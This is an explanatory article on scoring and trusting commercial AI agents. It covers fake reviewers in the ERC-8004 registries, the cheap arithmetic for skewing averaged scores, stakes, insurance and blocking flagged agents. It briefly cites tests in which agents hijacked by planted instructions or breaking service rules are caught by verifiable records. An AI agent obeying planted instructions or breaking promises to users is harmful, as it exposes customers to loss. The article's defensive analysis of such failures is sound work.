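Kamvar and colleagues found in simulations that EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files people downloaded, even when malicious participants cooperated. The method assumes that participants who serve others well also report honestly, but a shop that treats its customers well might still lie about a competitor. A trusted reporter's account also becomes worth stealing. An honest newcomer that nobody trusts yet has a score of zero, so to give such participants a chance, Kamvar and colleagues had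 the system pick one with a score of zero for a tenth of downloads.

### ERC-8004's three registries

The largest public test of open scoring for AI agents is ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Its three registries work as follows:

1. The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it and says where to reach its services.
2. The *Reputation Registry* holds reports. A report consists of a number, two optional labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to further details, such as proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke their own reports, but a revoked report stays visible.
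3. The *Validation Registry* would record independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the job with money at stake, for example, or supply a cryptographic proof.

A relying party chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and the Reputation Registry contract returns the average. The registry doesn't keep an official score, and the standard leaves any more sophisticated scoring to outside services.

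*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) originally required an agent to authorise each client who reviewed it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that fake reviewers could still inflate a score. In the *ERC-8004* forum thread, one contributor argued for dropping authorisation because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks. The deployed contracts let anyone except an agent's owner and the owner's approved operators review the agent without authorisation, and the score can be any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

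Authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to sabotage an agent. But an operator could still have authorised its own fake clients, and it could have avoided bad reviews by refusing to authorise customers it expected to complain.

*erc 8004 agents onchain*, a developer's blog post, reports that ERC-8004 was still a draft in spring 2026 and that its Validation Registry was still under revision. *AgentValve*, which cites figures from October 2026, also describes ERC-8004 as a proposed standard.

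### What the registries contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains, from launch until 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the linked files, the transaction fees and related payments. They left out the Validation Registry because they found no working deployment of it.

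| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reports without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with at least one report | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
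| Of these, left with none after removal of flagged reports | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row probably overstates how many agents worked. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but Xiong and colleagues counted services declared in a registration file, whether or not anything answered at the address. Reviewers also rated agents that had no description. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 agents with reports had no link to a registration file.

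A report had "evidence of an interaction" if its linked file contained a payment reference or named a task. An honest customer may not bother to attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers had made but not mentioned. They focused on x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for individual web requests, usually in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent anyone a USDC transfer of the kind that x402 uses. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but the low percentage makes it less likely that the missing evidence was just an oversight.

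### How the study identified suspected fake reviewers

A new account on these blockchains usually needs some of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the first account that funded it, then to the first account that funded that one, and so on. If several reviewers led back to the same source, on one chain or across all three, the researchers flagged them as a possible coordinated group.

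The test infers who controls the accounts from who first funded them, and it can be wrong. Unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange could receive their first funds from the same account. The study excluded smart contracts as funders, but that doesn't exclude an exchange that pays from an ordinary account. The test also misses an attacker who funds each reviewer from a different source or funds them through a contract. In one case the study describes on Base, an account funded 80 reviewers through a contract. Each reviewer gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the reviewers never did anything again.

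The content of the reports supports some of the flags. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reports on 312 agents, about three-quarters of all reports on that chain. Nearly three in four of these 21,863 reports gave a score of exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 reports on three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. These patterns look automated, but a genuine monitoring service could also produce automated reports.

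For most rated agents on BSC and Base, removing the flagged reports leaves no score at all. For agents with both flagged and unflagged reports, Xiong and colleagues subtracted the score without flagged reports from the original score, so a positive difference means the flagged reports had raised the score. The median difference was +11.0 points on Ethereum, −9.1 on BSC and −0.2 on Base. Removing flagged reports therefore tends to lower scores on Ethereum and raise them on BSC, although their description of the results could give the impression that removal raised scores on Ethereum. Flagged reports can lower a score without any intent to sabotage. For example, a program that gives every agent 70 lowers the score of an agent whose other reports average 90.

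Ethereum has the fewest reports, but its suspected fakes look the most deliberate. There, 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a listed service had flagged reports, compared with 9% of rated agents with no link to a file. Customers would be most likely to choose agents with a valid file and a listed service. On Base, the share was above 90% for every type of agent, which looks more like somebody rating everything in the registry.

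### What the numbers measured

Even without fake reports, the averages would be hard to interpret, because reviewers used the same field for different things. On Base, 764 reports had values above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. If one customer gives an agent 90 out of 100 and another person reports that it earned $1,600, its average is 845. Averaging only reports with the same label helps only partly, because on Ethereum some reports labelled "review" used a scale from 0 to 5 and others used 0 to 100.

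If scores reflected an agent's quality, its scores on two chains should roughly agree. For 159 agents with reports on both BSC and Base, the correlation was 0.05, and for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base it was 0.14. Neither was statistically significant. However, nearly all the agents in the first group had BSC scores between 90 and 100, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little.

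In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found a positive association between activity and adjusted reputation in Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026, but doesn't regard it as strictly causal. Better agents may attract more business, but an operator could produce the same pattern by promoting its agent energetically.

### Two attacks on an average

If *n* reports average *m*, one more report can move the average to any target τ. The attacker only has to give it the value

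*x* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9. An attacker can bring that average to zero with a single report of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The contract allows this, and the fee on any of the three chains is normally a few cents or less. A longer record gives almost no protection, because an attacker facing ten times as many honest reports can enter a number ten times as large.

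The attack works only on relying parties that count the attacker's report in their average. The contract requires them to name the reviewers to count, and the standard's designers warn against including every reviewer. But a shop new to the registry has no good way to choose reviewers, because the expected services for rating them did not yet exist at the time of the study.

Limiting values to between 0 and 100 stops this attack but allows a slower one. To raise an average from *m* to τ, the attacker needs

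*k* = *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with 10 reports averaging 85 needs 10 × 5/10, or 5 ratings of 100, to reach 90. The new average is (850 + 500)/15, which is exactly 90. At the median fee, this costs about 1.4 cents on Base and 28 cents on Ethereum. With 1,000 reports at the same average, it takes 500 top ratings, or about $1.35 on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each chain needs only one top rating to reach 90, counting only labels that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100.

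Pulling a rival down is cheaper still. If an agent has 1,000 reports averaging 95, 56 ratings of zero take it below 90.

The Beta formula is just as easy to fool if the shop believes every report. Faking 32 good reports on Base would cost about nine cents and give a new agent a score of 33/34, or 0.97, the same as the agent with 98 genuine good reports and 2 bad ones.

Little money was at stake when the study ended. On Base, the median agent with an identifiable payment had received $0.70 in total, not counting payments that Xiong and colleagues couldn't match to an agent. They didn't examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score. But their results show that the fee for submitting a report won't deter manipulation if larger sums ever depend on these scores.

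### Medians

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes for the next version of the standard but haven't built or tested them. One is to replace the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values.

Using the median prevents a single extreme report from distorting an agent's score. To bring the most-rated agent's score to zero, an attacker would then need roughly as many fake reports as there are honest ones, which would still cost only about $4 on Base and $85 on Ethereum. For the agent with 10 reports averaging 85, the median may raise the number of fake reports needed from 5 to about 10. Most agents have far fewer reports than that, with an average of 4.3 per rated agent on Base and 2.0 on Ethereum. Four fake reports can decide the score of an honest newcomer with three genuine ones.

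Medians also hide failures that affect a minority of customers. If 60 customers give an agent 100 and the other 40 give it zero, its median is 100. An average that drops extreme values has a milder form of this problem, since it may drop the orders that went badly wrong. The shop cares about those orders, so it would do better to record serious harm separately.

### Limits on each reviewer

The Reputation Registry lets one reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent up to 1,181 times. Counting only one report per reviewer for each agent would remove nearly all of these ratings and reduce the 21,863 reports from the twenty BSC reviewers to about 2,800.

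The limit would not affect the 80 accounts on Base, which rated each agent only once. An attacker who meets such a limit can open more accounts, and the added cost is mainly the fee for funding them. Honest newcomers would lose more, since a new assistant with 200 successful orders from two loyal customers would have only two reports. A gentler rule could count each repeat report for progressively less, so that regular customers still add to the score.

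Requiring a large number of reports has a similar effect. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining ERC-8004 records from several chains, halves the score of an agent with one report and gives full weight only to scores based on at least 1,024. An honest newcomer might need years to collect that many, while someone could fake them all on Base for about $2.80, though another check might filter them out.

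### Proof of payment

A registry could also accept reports only from paying customers. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody verifies what a reviewer puts there. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the reports with a declared payment, the same share as among reports without evidence. On Ethereum, all 40 reports that declared a payment or a task came from flagged reviewers. Declared proof therefore doesn't work as a filter. The contract would have to check that the reviewer had paid the agent before writing the report.

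Payments are hard to check when they go through escrow. Of 669 payment references in reports on Base, 668 led to the same address, which belongs to an escrow service that holds clients' money until the work is done. The incoming payment doesn't identify the job, and the escrow service pays the agent at a different address from the one in the agent's ERC-8004 registration. A simple check for payments to the registered address would therefore reject the escrow service's genuine customers.

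Even a verified payment may come from the agent's own operator. The operator can send €100 from one account to another, write a positive report, and send the money back. This costs the operator only the money it can't recover. If a marketplace takes a 5% commission, €10,000 of fake business costs €500, whereas direct transfers cost almost nothing. A competitor can also qualify to write a negative report by buying something cheap.

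The main problem for honest newcomers is that they often start by working for free, so a rule that ignores unpaid work would make them charge strangers before they have a track record. Customers may also not want a public record linking them to everything they have bought.

The shop is better placed than these registries to score a shopping assistant, because its own order records show that the interaction took place and it knows whether the payment was reversed. Another retailer's report is no more reliable than that retailer, so the shop could accept reports only from retailers it knows.

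### Limits on each principal

An attacker can always open more accounts, so it makes sense to limit the influence of the person or company behind them. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by verified identity or by the source of their funds, and capping what each group can contribute. They would also extend the ban on owners reviewing their own agents to every account in the owner's funding group.

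Grouping reviewers by the source of their funds needs no new paperwork and would have limited the twenty BSC reviewers to one group's share of influence. But the study found these groups when reviewers had little reason to hide where their money came from. Once the source affects a score, an attacker will fund accounts separately. Customers who withdrew money from the same exchange would also share one cap on influence, so if a newcomer's first ten customers all used that exchange, their reports could count only as much as one group's.

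Verified identities are harder to multiply, provided that some form of identity binding can detect when two accounts belong to the same person. The five top ratings in the earlier example would then require five people. An operator might find five employees or friends to help, but would struggle to find five hundred. An honest newcomer shares the burden of verification with its customers, who have to prove who they are before their reports help it. Some won't bother, and losing even a few reports can harm a small agent.

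### Why the pattern of reports isn't enough

Medians and limits on each account do not stop an attacker from creating convincing fake reporters. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, prove that no formula can prevent this if it considers only who rated whom and treats all participants alike.

Suppose 500 shops and agents have rated each other, and one agent has the best score. A fraudster can create 500 names and make them rate each other in exactly the same pattern. One of the fake names is then in the same position as the best agent, so the formula has to give both the same score. Only trivial formulas resist this attack, such as one that gives everybody the same score regardless of the ratings.

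The result applies to scores that are meant to be the same for everyone, but not to those calculated from a participant that the relying party already has reason to trust, because the fraudster can copy every report but can't make the shop trust the copy. Cheng and Friedman show that some scores based on paths from that starting point do resist fake names. EigenTrust has a starting point too, but circular praise can still raise an agent's score. In the earlier example, an agent that exchanges praise with one fake reporter could multiply its score by up to 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8.

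A registry can also avoid this result by using information from outside the reports, such as verified identities or deposits. The proof assumes that new names are free.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) starts from trusted participants and sets a fixed limit on how much money can depend on one agent's trust in another. An agent can pay a stranger only if the paths of trust between them have enough unused capacity for the whole amount.

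In one example, honest agents have two links to a group that an attacker controls, and each link has a capacity of 10. They can therefore never have more than 20 at risk with the whole group. The attacker can add any number of fake members and declare capacities of 1,000 between them, but every payment still has to cross one of the two links. The limit rises only if honest agents extend more trust to somebody in the group.

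A payment reserves capacity along its path. If the buyer is satisfied or gives neutral feedback, the capacity becomes available again. If the buyer reports a failure, the capacity is permanently lost, so an attacker can't keep stealing through the same links.

This allows a different kind of sabotage, in which an attacker poses as a buyer, routes payments through honest agents, and complains each time to use up the trust between them. Zhang, Luo and Kate limit this by capping the number of links in each path and by letting an attacker gain capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest agents and giving positive feedback. With a maximum of four links, for example, every €1 paid to honest agents can destroy at most €3 of capacity between them.

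A prototype was tested on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with simulated attacks using up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed within the proven limit. However, the test wasn't run in a live market, and the limit protects people only if they extend no more trust than they can afford to lose. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is reasonable for a €400 order but prohibitive for agents that charge a few cents per request.

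Honest newcomers have the same difficulty as fake ones because nobody trusts them yet. *AgentValve* lets a new seller get its first trust link by paying a fee to one of the participants trusted from the start. An attacker can pay too, so the fee would have to be at least as large as the sum the new link puts at risk to make an attack unprofitable. An honest newcomer may not be able to afford that much.

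AgentValve protects buyers from dishonest sellers, but the shop, a seller worried about a buyer's agent, can use the same calculation. Suppose the shop will risk up to €500 on agents that another retailer recommends, and that retailer will risk €100 on the new assistant's operator. The shop can then accept up to €100 of orders at a time without knowing the operator, and praise from fake shops doesn't raise that limit. If no retailer will vouch for the operator, the shop can set aside €50 of its own money for the assistant's trial.

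## Making misconduct cost more than it pays

A high score brings the shopping assistant more orders, so its operator has a reason to protect the score. It also gives the operator access to more customers' cards, so misusing them once would pay more. Halborn, a security company, warns of agents that behave well for a long time to profit from one large malicious transaction. The shop needs to know when a good record will keep an operator honest, and what safeguards to add when it won't.

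### A model of reputation and temptation

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model a business that chooses in every period between honest work and theft. They call it an agent, but for the shop's assistant the party making this choice is the operator. The model has four parts:

1. *Reputation.* An identity has a reputation level and a depth of record, both between 0 and 1. The depth measures how much recent evidence supports the level.
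2. *Volume.* Level and depth together determine how much money customers entrust to the operator in a period. In the paper's numerical version, the volume *v* is the square root of level × depth, so a perfect score with a depth of 0.01 attracts only a tenth of the maximum.
3. *Honest work.* The operator earns a fee *f* on each euro of volume. It pays for the quality of its service, which improves its future reputation, and it loses the income it could have earned on any money it has staked.
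4. *Theft.* The operator takes a share θ of the volume, forfeits its stake and pays a cost *R* to start again. It then carries on with a damaged reputation or a new name.

If *s* is the stake as a share of the volume, and *k* is the rate of income lost on staked money, the payoffs in one period are:

Honest work: *fv* − *ksv* − the cost of good service

Theft: θ*v* − *sv* − *R*

### The stake needed for one period

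Leaving out the cost of good service, theft pays no more than honest work in the current period if

*s* ≥ (θ − *f* − *R*/*v*) / (1 − *k*)

Suppose the assistant's operator handles at most €10,000 of orders per period. It earns a 5% commission, could steal half the volume by redirecting deliveries, would pay €200 to start again, and could earn 4% per period on money it hasn't staked. With the maximum volume set to 1, the threshold is

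(0.5 − 0.05 − 0.02/1) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.43/0.96 ≈ 0.45

The operator therefore has to stake 45% of the volume, or about €4,500. With that stake, theft and honest work each bring in about €320.

A smaller operator can stake a smaller share, because the cost of starting again is fixed while the amount it could steal grows with its business. At a volume of €1,000 the required share is 26%, and below about €440 the operator needs no stake. A shop that relaxes its deposit rules for its most successful agents is therefore relaxing them for those that need to stake the largest share, at least over a single period.

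The formula leaves out the cost of good service, which makes the stake look too small. If good service costs the operator €300 per period, theft also saves it that money, and the threshold rises to 48%. The formula also leaves out the future value of a good reputation, which usually lowers the threshold by much more.

### When future income counts

Gatta and colleagues prove that an identity is never worth less to its owner when its reputation improves. That doesn't settle whether the owner will behave, since a better reputation raises the gain from theft too. The answer is simplest when reputation hardly changes from one period to the next. Without a stake, temptation then grows with reputation if

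θ > *f*/(1 − δ)

where δ is the operator's discount factor. The left side is what the operator can steal now from each euro of volume, and the right side is the value of earning the fee on that euro in every period from now on.

The table applies this limiting case to the same operator, assuming that a new name attracts 1% of the maximum volume. Without a stake, theft at the maximum volume, together with the business the operator can do afterwards, is worth €4,800 to €4,900 in every row.

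| Discount factor | Value of honest fees at maximum volume | Stake needed to prevent theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €500 | 45% |
| 0.5 | €1,000 | 41% |
| 0.8 | €2,500 | 29% |
| 0.9 | €5,000 | None |
| 0.95 | €10,000 | None |

An operator that values next period's income at 95% of this period's would lose too much future income by stealing, and a better reputation strengthens its reason to be honest. If it values next period's income at 80% and has no stake, it stays honest while its volume is below about €720 per period, but above that it gains more by stealing. The shop therefore learns little from the operator's good conduct at low volume about how it will behave once its volume grows.

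The one-period formula can require a much larger stake than necessary. The paper's numerical values include an extractable share of 0.7, a fee of 0.06 and a restart cost of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 3% cost of staking, the formula requires a stake of 61%, while the limiting case requires only about 8%. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model with very slow changes in reputation, temptation rose with reputation at low stakes, and theft was never worthwhile once the stake was large enough.

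They found that larger stakes and more patient operators reduced the range of reputations at which theft was profitable. But as they let reputation change faster, the simple formula became less accurate, and the temptation to steal sometimes both rose and fell as reputation improved. A marketplace whose scores respond quickly to new reports can't rely on the formula to set its deposits.

### A damaged name or a new one

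An operator that has stolen from its customers can keep its name, with a worse score, or start again under a new one. Suppose its reputation level and depth are both 0.9, and each new period counts for a tenth of the score. In the paper's numerical version, a theft that earns the worst possible rating lowers the level to 0.81, while the depth rises slightly because the operator is still doing business. Its volume falls from 90% of the maximum to 86%, whereas under a new name it would fall to 1%.

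The operator would rather keep its old name. Gatta and colleagues prove that theft becomes more attractive when more of the record survives it, if the future value of each reputation is held fixed. They also solved the full model, in which those values adjust, and found that forcing a restart generally left fewer cases in which theft was profitable.

Whitewashing, in which a thief abandons a bad name for a new one, is a worry only once the old name is worth less than a new one. A theft averaged into hundreds of good reports may not lower the name's worth that far, so the shop should let a proven theft override the average instead of adding it as one more bad report. A new name must also start with little business, which a trial period ensures.

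An operator that keeps a second established account in reserve can escape this penalty. A stake proportional to volume still works against such an operator, because the operator has to put up money for each account. This is the main advantage of stakes over reputation when the shop can't tell which accounts share an owner.

### What staking does to honest operators

In the example, a 45% stake costs the operator 1.8% of its volume in lost income, which reduces its 5% commission to 3.2%. Extra business is then worth less, so the operator has less reason to pay for the quality that attracts it. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an operator that is always honest, a larger stake never increases the best level of effort and may reduce it. They also find that effort tends to rise as the operator's record grows and to fall as its reputation approaches the top of the scale, where further improvement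 brings in less extra business.

Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on it, or accepting assets with few other uses, would reduce the cost to honest operators. Without such measures, a stake can make honest work unprofitable. If staked money could earn 12% per period elsewhere, the one-period threshold would be 49%, and the lost income would be 5.9% of volume, more than the operator's 5% commission. They exclude this case from their model and leave it for future work.

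The right stake also depends on who would leave the market if the stake were higher. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes institutions for an economy of agents. It lists as future work the task of finding the penalty that best limits misconduct while still leaving every honest participant better off staying in the market.

### Withheld payment, insurance and liability

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains why withholding an agent's payment often isn't enough. In one example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. A third party can hold the fee in escrow until somebody confirms the result, but the agent needs the $10 before it can start. Similarly, withholding the €20 commission on a €400 order doesn't recover the coffee machine.

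The one-period formula already assumes that a thief loses the current fee, so holding one period's commission in escrow only makes that assumption true. Holding commissions for longer can replace a deposit from the operator. If a marketplace withheld €500 each period, it would have the €4,500 that the formula requires after nine periods. This would suit an honest newcomer with little money, if it can wait that long for its income. Until then, the marketplace would need to limit how much the newcomer handles.

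Hua, Peng and colleagues propose insurance for the money that an agent needs in advance. In the currency example, the user pays an insurer a $0.20 premium, the agent's provider posts $1 as collateral, and the insurer covers the rest of the loss if the exchange goes wrong. They simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the insurer judged each risk correctly and charged only the expected loss, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the insurer became insolvent. When it doubled its premiums, it stayed solvent, but only 13% of jobs had cover and losses fell by 24%. An insurer that missed every risk attracted the most customers, insuring 82% of jobs, and lost by far the most money.

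Each simulated provider had a fixed failure rate, so none became more careful. Failures fell only because some jobs didn't go ahead after the provider refused to post collateral. Insurance can compensate victims without changing anyone's behaviour, especially if the customer pays the premium. It deters carelessness only if it costs the operator more when its agents do harm.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most of the risk from AI agents sits in "silent coverage", meaning general business insurance policies that neither mention agents nor charge for the risk they add. That risk is also hard to price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that cyber insurers already have little data on incidents and face many losses at once. Insuring agents involves the same problems, since one bad update to a popular model could lead thousands of operators to file claims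 on the same day.

Legal liability doesn't tie up an honest operator's money, and a court can award more than any deposit would hold. But the victim has to find the operator, prove the case and hope that the operator can pay. Contracts can also limit what she recovers. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm paying €20 a month could recover at most €240, less than the price of the coffee machine.

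Xu (2026) suggests in *The Agent Economy* that agents without money could stake their reputations instead. This would let them borrow, but it wouldn't compensate the lender. It also adds little deterrence, since an operator that plans to abandon its name has already accepted losing the reputation attached to it.

### Who decides that misconduct occurred

Somebody has to decide when an operator loses its stake. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a working version of one procedure:

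1. The operator publishes a promise that a program can check, such as "no payments to sellers outside this list", and deposits money behind it.
2. Software records the agent's actions and the permissions it received. It regularly sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so that the operator can't alter it later without detection.
3. A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond.
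4. The operator has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the record doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins.
5. The verifier runs the check. If it finds a violation, the user gets a fixed payout and her bond back. Otherwise the operator gets the bond.

Recording a session costs less than a cent, and the verifier takes under half a second even for a record with 10,000 entries. Making the check accurate is harder. The researchers tested it on three benchmarks using the records each system normally keeps, then repeated the test on two of the benchmarks with better records of what users had authorised.

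| Benchmark | Violating runs detected with ordinary records | With better records |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks with planted instructions) | 92–94% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench (customer-service rules) | 16–19% | 58–63% |
| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Overall, the check detected 63.6% of violating runs, or 79.8% with the better records. AgentDojo raises both figures, and it was probably the easiest test, because the researchers could write promises to match known attacks. One promise, for example, banned a specific phishing link. The customer-service result is more relevant to an assistant that skips a confirmation. If the customer agreed to the order only in conversation, the program has no reliable way to establish what she agreed to. (Even the correct answers are uncertain for the last two benchmarks. Three language models labelled the runs by majority vote, and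 agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 runs in one sample and 24 of 30 in the other.)

Missed violations make a larger stake necessary. Gatta and colleagues assume that theft always brings a penalty. If a thief gets caught only with probability *d*, and otherwise keeps both stake and name, the one-period threshold becomes

(θ − *f* − *dR*/*v*) / (*d*(1 − *k*))

For the operator in the example, a detection rate of 79.8% raises the required stake from 45% to 57% of its volume, and a rate of 63.6% raises it to 72%. In both cases the stake must exceed the amount the operator can steal. If the judge catches less than about 46% of thefts, the operator would have to stake more than its whole volume. The 79.8% and 63.6% rates come from tests of agents breaking rules, and an operator that steals deliberately would probably be harder to catch.

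Poor detection also discourages honest claims. Suppose a customer has a valid claim for €100 but only a one-in-five chance of convincing the verifier. If the bond is more than €25, she loses money on average by claiming.

False alarms penalize honest operators. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues found them in 6.7% of compliant runs with ordinary records and 7.4% with better records. In one case, an agent emailed hotel details to the user's wife at an address the user had supplied, but the check flagged the message because the address wasn't on its list. If 6.7% of honest orders forfeited a 45% stake, the operator would lose 3% of its volume. The stake already costs it 1.8% in lost income, so its 5% commission would shrink to 0.2%. The loss would be smaller if customers didn't claim every time, but the operator would have to rely on that.

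A judge can also be bribed. An operator about to lose €4,500 comes out ahead if a favourable verdict costs any less than that. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest, but suggest that a cryptographic proof could replace it, which would leave nobody to bribe. Halborn proposes that people who vouch for an agent's score should stake money on it. A marketplace could ask the same of its judges, but it would then need somebody to decide when a judge had cheated.

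A cryptographic proof also can't help if the record was false from the start. The procedure protects a record after the software has made it, but relies on the operator to install the software honestly and cover every relevant action. An operator that plans to steal might not. The procedure is therefore better suited to a company that wants to guarantee its agent's behaviour than to the thief in Gatta and colleagues' model.

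The deposit is also vulnerable. An operator that knows how to make its agent break a promise can pose as a user, claim the payouts and recover its own money before the real victims file. A marketplace could destroy half of every forfeited deposit so that the operator recovers only half, but real victims would then get less too. A fixed deposit can also run out. If it covers ten payouts and the agent harms a thousand customers, most of them have to wait for the operator to add money, which a dishonest operator has no reason to do.

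Many disputes can't be settled by a program. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separates harms that a contract can settle by rule from those that need an arbitrator and those that the scheme excludes. To settle a harm automatically, the contract has to specify in advance details such as what evidence counts and how to calculate the payout. A duplicate order could qualify, because the shop has a record of it and knows the price. A person would have to decide whether the assistant chose a poor coffee machine.

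### Whose incentives a stake changes

The operator in Gatta and colleagues' model knows that it is stealing, compares sums of money and keeps whatever it gains. This reasonably describes a company that might rob its customers, but not an operator whose assistant orders four machines by mistake, because that operator never chose the outcome.

A stake can still encourage care if the rules also penalise mistakes. In Gatta and colleagues' model, staking can only reduce effort because honest work never forfeits the stake. Suppose instead that the operator forfeits €360 for every bad order. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 would save the operator €3.60 per order, so it would spend up to that much on a better model or an extra check. Once further care costs more than it saves, the remaining forfeits are just an expense. Insurance handles such losses better than individual deposits,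 since one mistake could otherwise bankrupt a small operator.

A hijacker loses nothing when the hijacked agent's operator forfeits its stake. The forfeit still gives the operator a reason to secure its agent, and the victim may get compensation. But payouts can also attract attackers. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept claims from users who deliberately trick an agent into breaking a promise, reasoning that the agent should keep its promises whatever a user types. This works like a reward for finding security flaws, except that the operator pays again each time somebody uses the same flaw in a new session.

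Limiting what the agent can take helps against both thieves and hijackers. If the shop's spending caps cut the extractable share from 50% to 20%, the one-period stake would fall from 45% to 14%, and a hijacker would also get less.

Some agents may have no operator who cares about the money, for instance because the operator has abandoned them. A deposit may not deter the agent itself, and experiments on language models would be needed to find out. The deposit can still compensate the first few victims. If the shop also requires a minimum balance for each order, the agent has to stop ordering once the deposit falls below that minimum, unless somebody adds more.

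## Blocking an agent and letting it back

Deposits and spending caps limit what the shop can lose while an agent stays connected, but sometimes the shop has to disconnect it. Suppose the shop's fraud software flags the assistant because its orders look unusual. Each further order may be another loss if the flag is correct, but blocking the assistant by mistake turns away paying customers, and other shops may rely on this shop's report and block it too.

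### What counts as proof

When harmful agents are rare, most of a good detector's alarms can be false. The same problem arises when a shop tries to detect a few agents among many human visitors. Suppose 10,000 agents use a marketplace and 1% of them are harmful. The detector catches 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and the marketplace blocks every agent it flags.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
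|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not blocked | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| All agents | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the blocks are right. If 10% of the agents were harmful, 84% of the same detector's blocks would be right, so a flag is more likely to be right in a group with a lot of fraud than among agents with long, clean records.

It also matters whether the 2% applies to each agent or each check. If the marketplace checks every agent daily and the errors are independent, it will flag 45% of harmless agents at least once in thirty days. (In practice, the same unusual but honest agents would probably set off the detector repeatedly, so the share would be lower.)

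A flag should therefore lead to an investigation rather than a permanent block. Comparing the customer's original request with the order the assistant placed gives much better evidence that something went wrong, though it may still not show who was responsible. Chan and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on IDs, warn that if somebody else has used an agent's ID, the agent's innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They recommend against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, or as the only evidence, in an investigation.

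The shop also has to know what the customer allowed. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who told Reuters that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer voluntarily shared her login details. But she may not have agreed to everything the agent did with that access.

Breaches of a site's own rules are often easier to prove. Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying line of text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Once Amazon knows that a request came from an agent, it can check for the line. But a missing line shows only that the agent broke this rule, not that it cheated or harmed a customer. A shop that puts both kinds of breach on one record will mislead anyone who later reads it.

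### Suspending at once or allowing a cure period

The shop rarely has time to settle all this before the next order arrives. Whether it should suspend the assistant in the meantime depends on how likely the flag is to be right, and on what each mistake costs. If *q* is the chance that the flag is right, *H* is the loss a harmful agent would cause before someone finishes the review, and *C* is the cost of suspending a harmless one, suspension pays when

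*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*

With 95 correct flags and 198 wrong ones, *H* must be more than about 2.1 times *C*. If a day's suspension costs the shop €300 in lost profit, the shop should suspend the agent at once only when a harmful agent could cost it more than about €625 that day.

A milder measure can be better than either blocking an agent or leaving it alone. Suppose a harmful agent left alone would cost €5,000 in a day. If the marketplace holds each flagged agent's orders until the customer confirms them by phone, it loses a fifth of the honest agents' business, and each harmful agent still costs €100.

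| Response to all 293 flags | Cost from harmless agents | Loss from harmful agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for a day | €0 | €475,000 | €475,000 |
| Suspend for a day | €59,400 | €0 | €59,400 |
| Hold orders for confirmation | €11,880 | €9,500 | €21,380 |

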